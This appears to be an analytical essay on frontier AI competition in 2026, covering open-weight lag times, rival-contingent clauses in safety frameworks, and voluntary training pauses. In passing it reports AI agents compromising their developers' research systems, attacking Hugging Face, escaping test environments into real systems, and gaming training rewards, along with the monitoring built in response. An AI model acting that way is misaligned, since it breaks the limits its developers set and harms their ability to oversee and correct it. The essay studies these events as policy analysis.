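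| Google | Gemma 4, April 2026 (31 billion) | 15 | Gemini models are closed |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | No score | The first Muse Spark is closed |
| Anthropic | None | None | Claude models are closed |

Meta said in August that it would also publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios described that model and Muse Glimmer as the largest American open-source models. Amazon has since published Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the front on 1 December.

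This pattern fits the curse better than the capability ranking does. The developer with the most worried staff gives away none of its models, and the leader most relaxed about the usual dangers wants everyone to have the technology. The companies' policy positions follow the same pattern. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights in July, when the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei also opposed a ban, but he disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

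However, some individual decisions are hard to predict from a developer's level of worry. Z.ai publishes its weights even though its chief executive signed the call for a prohibition. Musk's staff are missing from the July statement, but Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as available only through xAI's own service. Under Zuckerberg, Meta published its Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and returned to open weights in August. His beliefs about risk may have changed in that time, but probably not twice in opposite directions.

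Commercial position probably explains much of this. A company with few customers can win users by giving its model away, while a company that sells access to the best model has more to lose by doing so. Forlini doubts the high-minded reasons given on all sides and points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Alibaba's move from open to closed flagship models would make sense if it thinks they are worth selling.

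Releasing a model openly is also different from reaching a capability. By July, OpenAI had been selling a model at least as capable as Kimi K3 for four months. So Moonshot's open release made that general level of ability impossible to recall, but didn't introduce one that more worried companies had refused to release.

Models that a leader holds back are a better test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that outside evaluators couldn't test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. An earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 165 in April on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on that index in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. If open models gain about 14 points a year in cybersecurity, as frontier models do in general ability, one should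 match Mythos Preview around February 2027. Anthropic's restriction would then have kept that level of skill out of open circulation for about ten months. This is a rough guess, since some cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests.

### The gap in months

Meta and xAI were about seven months behind the frontier in July 2026. xAI's Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July with a score of 153.9, which OpenAI had first passed on 11 December 2025. Given the uncertainty in Grok's score, the gap could be anywhere from five to nearly eight months. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out a day later with almost the same score and the same lag.

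Epoch AI's scores also show how these lags have changed.

| Developer | Earlier model | Months behind | Later model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | 3 | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 7 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 7 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | 1 | V4 Flash 0731, July 2026 | 8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 3 | Qwen 3.8 Max, August 2026 | 5 |
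| Moonshot | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 |

xAI and DeepSeek fell further behind and Meta stayed where it was, while Moonshot caught up. Moonshot's improvement was steady, with lags of 204, 173, 153 and 133 days for its four main releases between November 2025 and July 2026. Raschka's measure, which uses a different index, gives a lag of 95 days for Kimi K3 and only 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

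These figures depend heavily on the index. DeepSeek's R1 was one month behind by Epoch AI's scores and more than four by Raschka's. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a Mozilla estimate that agrees with Epoch AI's for Kimi K3. In the spring, Second Thoughts suggested that Chinese models were about eight months behind, because they do better on benchmarks than in real use. Cloutier and colleagues add that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set of benchmarks is a bad way to compare models over several years.

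A developer's lag grows from the day it releases a model until it releases the next one. Kimi K3 was free to download by 28 July, and its lag had grown from 95 days to more than six months by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded it on 4 November. The new model's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. Users of Moonshot's best open model have therefore been between two and six months behind, depending on the date.

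The same number of months can cover very different amounts of progress. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points on the index Raschka uses, a lag of three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Amazon's Ergo by 14 points, a lag of about three months. If the leading developers are speeding up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows.

These lags count only released models, and even the public version of Claude Fable 5 was weaker than it could have been. It sent prompts flagged by Anthropic's safeguards to an older model, which happened on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index. The leaders are therefore probably more than seven months ahead of Meta and xAI, unless those two also have more capable models than they have released.

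Meta and xAI, the least worried American developers, are too far behind to be the main limit on how long a leader can wait. Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 about six weeks after its release, and OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level. If one of these three companies paused, either of the others could overtake it long before Meta or xAI could. If all three paused, Moonshot would probably be next, two to four months behind them, and its leaders have made no traceable statement about the risk.

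## Whether company safety rules give way to the least careful rival

Google caught up with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in about six weeks, so a company that holds a model back to make it safer can lose its lead before the safety work is done. Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, and several have also written clauses on what they may do if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards. These clauses are the most direct way for the least careful developer to set the standard for everyone else.

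Suppose three companies have safeguards that rate 5, 3 and 1 on some scale, and each company's rules let it lower its safeguards to match its lowest rival's. If the two more careful companies choose to do so, all three end at 1, even though none has changed its mind about the danger. The real clauses are narrower than this, though some only slightly.

### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm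 without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

The commitment always had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards an imminent catastrophe. From October 2024 the conditions were much less extreme. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee, points to this older language in the personal account *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and admits that readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably.

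Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the exception the policy's starting point. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its reason, quoted earlier, is that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. On this argument, the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and one company's pause might raise it.

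The gap between the plans and the recommendations is widest for AI that can automate AI research. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models, not even a malicious employee with full access or a team backed by a leading state. Making that argument would probably require controls that bind even the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold calls for ambitious security research, central logs of critical development work that AI systems scan for threats, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and reports that outsiders review. A company could do all of this and still be unable to make the recommended argument.

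By its own account, Anthropic changed the policy before the danger it describes had appeared. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. His remark is consistent with that account, because a rival can move fast and still have decent safeguards. On that account, expecting a careless rival was enough for Anthropic to drop the promise.

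Rivals were only part of the explanation. When Anthropic announced the change, it also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company would struggle to meet alone. A company that expects to miss its future targets has a reason to relax them even if it has no competitors. I doubt anyone outside Anthropic can say how much each reason counted.

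The protections on existing models did not fall. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current safeguards whatever its rivals do. These include filters that block dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways around them. In the example of the three companies, Anthropic withdrew a promise to reach level 5 later but kept the level it already had.

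### The case the new promises leave out

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do, depending on its competitors' position, once it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One promise, described earlier, applies when Anthropic has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and to delay its own models for as long as that takes, if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained.

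This second promise is fragile because it depends on "all" close competitors producing a convincing argument, so one careless company is enough to stop it from applying for everybody. If each competitor has an independent 80 percent chance of producing one, the promise applies 64 percent of the time with two close competitors and only 41 percent of the time with four.

Neither promise covers the case in which a competitor is close behind and can't show that its models are safe, which is the case the unilateralist's curse describes. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but readers can't predict from this what the company would do.

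Mowshowitz is right, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic's new policy no longer sets a fixed standard that a model must meet before release. The responsible scaling officer and the chief executive decide what is adequate. But the complaint that nothing has to happen before a release ("You can just release things") is a little too strong. The officer still approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

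Anthropic's policy makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Anthropic must also compare its models and precautions with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It must admit when a model's risk is high in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution is small.

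*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. The test is whether AI is doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. On 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. METR, which reviewed the unredacted evidence from the summer, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the speed-up was 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

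OpenAI is roughly level with Anthropic, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model. The promise that applies to a leader therefore probably doesn't bind it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November.

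### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. The framework has a section on what happens if another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if

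- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

These terms are much stricter than Anthropic's for when a rival lacks protections, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the first. OpenAI also has its internal Safety Advisory Group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, including whatever is known about their safeguards, when the group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless release elsewhere could therefore lower what the group regards as sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause. The framework does not require OpenAI to tell the public when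 the group takes other companies' models into account.

OpenAI has since had to apply the framework to a much more dangerous model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity and said that this required stronger safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was already rewriting the framework by then, and Astra's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. So when OpenAI's rules were most severely tested, it added a safeguard that required substantial extra computing. Its own accident at least partly prompted this, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities together as the reasons for urgency.

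### Google DeepMind, Meta and developers without a framework

Google DeepMind was the third frontier developer to adopt a framework, in May 2024. The February 2025 version said that some precautions would have much less social value unless the whole field took them, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This broad reservation included none of OpenAI's conditions, which were confirmation, public notice and a minimum.

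The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement overall but says that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Outsiders might not find out if Google relaxed a safeguard because of a rival.

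Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this makes a separate clause on rivals unnecessary, because whether a model crosses a threshold already depends on what rivals have released. If three companies released equally dangerous models one after another, only the first would uniquely enable the scenario. The second and third would stay below the threshold however dangerous they were, because people could already get the same capabilities from the first.

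A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI judges whether a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Under either test, all three models in the example would count as dangerous. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm must be new. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria, but OpenAI's version adds the 2021 date and excludes help from frontier AI, so a rival's release can't redefine the risk.

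METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta and xAI but no Chinese company. Z.ai is absent although, under its earlier name Zhipu, it promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which have all released strong open-weight models, are also missing. A developer without published rules doesn't need a clause that lets it relax them, and its releases are the most likely to trigger such clauses in other companies' policies.

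### How the conditions stop the fall

The table covers the same three companies, with safeguards at 5, 3 and 1, on the assumption that each does as little as its rules allow.

| Rule | First company | Second company | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the lowest rival | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at least one level above the lowest rival | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Keep a minimum of 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Make no cut that raises overall risk | 5 | 3 | 1 |
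| Match the best rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a careless rival achieves little by itself, since a company could keep it while its own level of protection fell from 5 to 2, provided the rival's was lower. A fixed minimum achieves more, and governments have started to set one. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's and New York's AI laws and for the EU's AI Act.

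The condition on overall risk is the strongest, but the fourth row assumes that every safeguard still prevents some harm. Whether it does depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 100 people want a model's help to make a weapon, and a careless rival's model will help anyone who can get it. If all 100 can get it and the two models are equally capable, a careful company that drops its safeguards adds no danger. If only 60 can get it, dropping the safeguards helps the other 40, which the condition forbids. After an open-weight release, the number who can't get help elsewhere may be small.

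Accidents are different, because a rival's recklessness does not make one's own model safer to run. Suppose a careless company has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its models and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. If the two chances are independent, the probability of at least one accident is 10.9 percent. If the careful company relaxes its controls to match, the probability rises to 19 percent. A company that honoured the condition would therefore have to keep its controls on misaligned models even if nobody else had any. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent test, only the extra approvals and disclosures.

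Confirmation and public notice also guard against mistakes, because companies know little about one another's safeguards. If the first company believes the second is at 2 when it is really at 3, and drops to 2 to match, the second may follow, starting a race to the bottom even though no company was careless. Requiring proof makes that less likely. Public notice lets critics challenge the claim, though every other company also learns from it that a rival has just relaxed its safeguards.

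### Whether anyone has used the clauses

No company is known to have formally invoked one of these clauses. This is some evidence that OpenAI hasn't, because its framework requires it to announce doing so. Anthropic's latest assessment also seems to be based mainly on its own models. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims, for example, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This is a claim about absolute risk that doesn't depend on rivals being worse.

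Nobody has used the clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival, but this is weak evidence that rivals have no influence, because the event that triggers the clause may not have happened. There is a reasonable argument that it has, however. OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity includes automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on several versions of Firefox, and once people can download a model, its maker can't monitor what they do with it. If that counts as High capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could have relaxed its own protections in the autumn of 2026, but it strengthened them instead.

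The more serious problem is that a company can loosen its rules without the clause, by rewriting the whole policy, as Anthropic did, or by changing what counts as crossing a threshold. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the automated-research threshold crossed if progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This is defensible because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. But anyone watching only for announcements that a rival clause had come into force would miss such a change. Anthropic's board can approve these revisions after consulting the trust, but the company publishes each one with a list of changes.

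### How far practice has converged

Amodei thinks that careful companies mostly raise their rivals' standards rather than lower their own. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the effect is stronger when the leading company sets the example, and that leading also speeds up the field.

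He has an interest in believing this, but the documents partly support him. One company had a safety framework in September 2023, and twelve later did. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do it. Excuses for weaker safeguards may spread in the same way, since Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower safeguards in response to a rival six months before OpenAI published a similar clause.

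AI companies' safety grades are not bunched near the bottom, as they should be if every company sank to the level of the lowest. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while none of the other five, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got above a D. Five months earlier, OpenAI had a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and both Z.ai and DeepSeek had failed. The weakest companies improved over that period, and the top companies held or raised their grades, whereas matching the weakest would have lowered them.

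*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, an August 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, found an even wider spread when it scored 16 companies' public conduct against eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, the lowest company scored 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The index is the fairer comparison here because some of the 16, such as Adobe and Palantir, don't compete at the frontier and may face little pressure to match the others.

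In both sources, a company that takes precautions without disclosing them gets a low score. Both also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so they can't show whether it led other companies to relax their rules. But they are evidence against the idea that careful companies had already fallen to the level of careless ones after more than two years of intense competition.

The companies are most alike on the hardest precautions. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 companies zero for protecting their model weights from theft, and the average score on that commitment was 17 percent. No company in the index got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. These low scores could mean that competition keeps every company's standards low, or that nobody yet knows how to do better. Anthropic's decision to keep its most demanding standards as recommendations for the industry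 fits both explanations, since those standards are expensive for one company to meet alone and no company has shown that it can meet them for the most capable models.

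## What happened when worried developers held back in 2026

In February 2026, Jared Kaplan defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Firstpost quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". By August, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their training. Each had a close rival that could have used the time to get ahead. If the least worried developer or competition sets the pace, such delays should be rare, or rivals should quickly make them pointless.

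The table lists the two companies' main self-imposed delays. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning later trains it by trial and error, with rewards for success.

| What the company held back | Reason it gave | How long | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public release of Claude Mythos, from April | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Open-ended | OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to selected defenders in August and released GPT-6 Astra in September |
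| Anthropic: changes to its reinforcement learning tasks, April | Flaws that rewarded cheating | About a month | No known response |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its newest models, July | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Anthropic paused some training too, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning, after its July incidents | Its models' unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks, but longer for some tasks | OpenAI was also holding back some training |
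| OpenAI: some internal uses of Astra, from 7 August | Possibly critical hacking ability | Public release after 27 days | Anthropic said it did not need to pause, and Zuckerberg argued against delays |
| Anthropic: pretraining of a recent model | Time for more security | Undisclosed | Unknown |

### Withholding Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Around the same time, the company said it would not release the model publicly, Gizmodo reports, and instead offered it to selected users for defensive work.

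The unilateralist's curse predicts that a less worried company will release what a worried one withholds. OpenAI did release Astra, a model it rated Critical in cybersecurity, 149 days after Anthropic's disclosure. But Astra had extra safeguards, and by then Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking. The companies were competing, but neither gave the public an unprotected model. An open-weight model with the same skills would come closest to undoing Anthropic's decision, but in October the best open-weight models had still not caught up with the first version of Mythos.

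By withholding Mythos, Anthropic alone kept a dangerous level of skill out of general circulation for at least six months. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that restraint by one developer achieves nothing. Continuing to withhold Mythos probably also cost Anthropic less once it had Fable 5 to sell.

### Pausing training

OpenAI had delayed releases before, but MTS Live's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* describes its 2026 pause as the first time in its ten-year history that it had stopped some training on its own over safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research systems, and later restored the service with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant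 to release. In mid-August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited these pauses to the employees' July statement. That is doubtful for OpenAI, which shut down the training service eight days before the statement appeared. OpenAI also acted before Anthropic's pause, since Anthropic began looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own.

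OpenAI's pause therefore counts against a strict version of the competition view. But a company that finds its own agents loose in its research systems has to shut down part of those systems, whatever it believes about extinction. OpenAI may also have feared losing staff. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

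On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But on 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its own models got into real computer systems during tests. It built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, then resumed most of the training. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Both leading companies had some training on hold at about the same time, without any known agreement, so pausing put each at less of a disadvantage.

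Anthropic's work in the spring is better evidence of restraint, because it came before the July incidents. In February the company discarded three days of training on an early version of Mythos after the model started gaming its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off training, and stopped developing most new product features. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

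That must have put Anthropic at some disadvantage, though it has not said how much. Amodei claims more broadly that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead to do what it thought right. Mowshowitz replies that it does so only sometimes, and that it has occasionally had no choice. Outsiders can check little of this. For example, an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned the delay to pretraining to Mills in November, but Mills's report does not identify the model or say how long the delay lasted.

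### Limiting Astra

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Platformer called this the first time an AI company had publicly limited its own use of a model. Altman wrote that the company needed a little longer to release Astra safely, "but hopefully not too long".

OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the limits delayed the release by at most 27 days, and by less if OpenAI had planned to release it after 7 August anyway. Counting from the July shutdown, the two episodes together delayed it by at most 45 days.

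The Next Web also reports that in the week after 7 August, OpenAI cut the computing power for Astra-class models by 59.2 percent and raised it for its other models by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the cut. These figures imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025.

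The limits still did some good. Experiments on weaker models are less dangerous and probably advance the frontier less than the same amount of work on Astra would have. But restricting one model is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing the company down, because it can use most of the freed computing power elsewhere.

### Holds by the government

The Trump administration also intervened over Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and later over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Platformer. Government-imposed holds show that officials can slow a release whatever the developer thinks of the risk, but they are no evidence that a worried company will restrain itself or that its rivals will let it.

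They also make some of the companies' own decisions harder to interpret. OpenAI's limited offer of GPT-5.6 Sol to people who defend computer systems looks like an imitation of Anthropic's handling of Mythos, but the government may have influenced it. In August the federal review was officially voluntary, and nobody had published its details. The decision to withhold Mythos in April is easier to interpret, because Axios attributes the administration's new role as gatekeeper to Anthropic's disclosures about that model.

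### What the leaders promised

Over the period of these delays, the leaders of both companies began to call for a slower pace. The table separates what each statement required of its author's own company from what depended on other people.

| Statement | Binding on the company at once | Dependent on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, 4 June | Nothing | A globally coordinated way to pause |
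| Jakub Pachocki's essay, 6 September | Withhold further scaling "as needed", with no stated trigger | Mandatory safety standards and international coordination |
| Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing, 12 September | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Common limits among democracies, then a global agreement |
| OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, 22 November | Nothing until rivals agree | A level of capability that no developer would cross |
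| OpenAI's new release requirements, November | Meet them before releasing a model | Nothing |

When Anthropic made its June call, it also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Critics said the call was cover for Anthropic's planned share offering, according to The Executive Brief. Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor who has advised Meta, doubted that a pause could work for Chinese companies or open models. He suggested a narrower agreement to slow consumer releases separately from development. This would be easier to check, but companies could keep training stronger models and using them for research, so it would do little about recursive self-improvement.

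Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains most clearly why someone this worried would keep developing AI. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence, for instance to secure computer systems before attackers get equally good ones. He also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he denies that greatly speeding up the field is "the right collective action". The situation he describes closely resembles the two-company game described earlier.

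His promise to withhold scaling is real, but OpenAI decides when withholding is needed, and he names no test result that would oblige it to stop. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until auditors, governments or international bodies enforce shared standards.

Six days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though "progress will still seem fast". He says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so there was little to learn from studying them, whereas studying current models can teach researchers a lot about what goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

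Anthropic committed only to the first of his three steps, which is to let outside evaluators check whether it keeps its promises. That makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development. By the end of November, the company had begun working with the evaluators.

Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all quickly agreed with Amodei that a slower pace was needed. Musk's agreement matters for the curse because staff of xAI, which he owns, were missing from the July statement, and one might have expected him to refuse. Isaac does not list Zuckerberg among those who agreed. Zuckerberg had published his case against such delays a month earlier, while OpenAI was restricting Astra.

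OpenAI's November proposal went further by suggesting a way to measure the limit. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published, where lower is better: GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8. GPT-4's score is only 8 percent lower than GPT-3.5's, so differences in how companies split text into tokens could affect scores more than a whole generation of models does. Anthropic later shared some of its own scores, according to Newsroom America, so the proposal has at least brought out information that the companies used to keep private.

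Of the items in the table, only OpenAI's new release requirements could slow a company without anyone else's help or a further decision to hold back. A spokesperson told Mills that they "could" slow releases, though how much depends on how strict they are. The requirements don't cover training.

People who want a much longer slowdown find all this inadequate. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is far shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

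### Worry and speed

Leaders sounded more worried as the year went on, and progress accelerated. Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index in the summer with about 162, and its successor Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. The best score rose by about 12 points in those four or five months, compared with the five or six expected from the earlier trend of 14 points a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in front as they grew more alarmed. If the least worried developer set the pace, they should have slowed down and a less worried company should have passed them. Their lead instead fits the view that the most worried developers set the pace, which predicts that general fear leaves a company's speed unchanged or raises it. It fits the competition view equally well.

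The brief pauses are slight evidence for the marginal-risk rule over competition alone, because both companies slowed after seeing their own models misbehave. But the pauses were so short that competition could still have determined nearly everything else.

Faster progress may also have increased the worry. One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down is that progress has sped up since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents did less total work than its human researchers before June, and about three times as much by mid-August. If automation both sped up research and worried the people watching it, worry and speed would rise together even if worry had no effect on speed or slightly reduced it.

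A slowdown might also take months to appear in the scores, because companies train a model well before they release it. The effect of holding back a large training run in August may only be visible in 2027. The known pauses were also too short to detect. If OpenAI had stopped all progress for two weeks, it would have lost about half a point at the earlier pace, or a little over one point at that autumn's pace. Nobody knows how high the scores would have gone without the pauses.

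### Whether rivals shortened the delays

The delays were far shorter than the time Amodei says would make a large difference. OpenAI's pause, for example, lasted two weeks. Which of the three accounts the delays support depends on whether the companies resumed because they had finished their safety work or because a rival was close.

Both companies describe conditions for resuming work rather than deadlines. Anthropic kept some training tasks on hold until people could review them, and OpenAI reviewed its paused work item by item, restarting what met the new standard. These accounts suggest that safety work determined when each company resumed, but each wrote its own conditions and could have made them easier to meet in order to resume sooner. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.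 Nolan thinks each company wanted to appear more careful than the other without slowing so much that it lost customers to a better model. Freedman expected the length of the pauses to depend on both market pressure and how hard it is to verify alignment.

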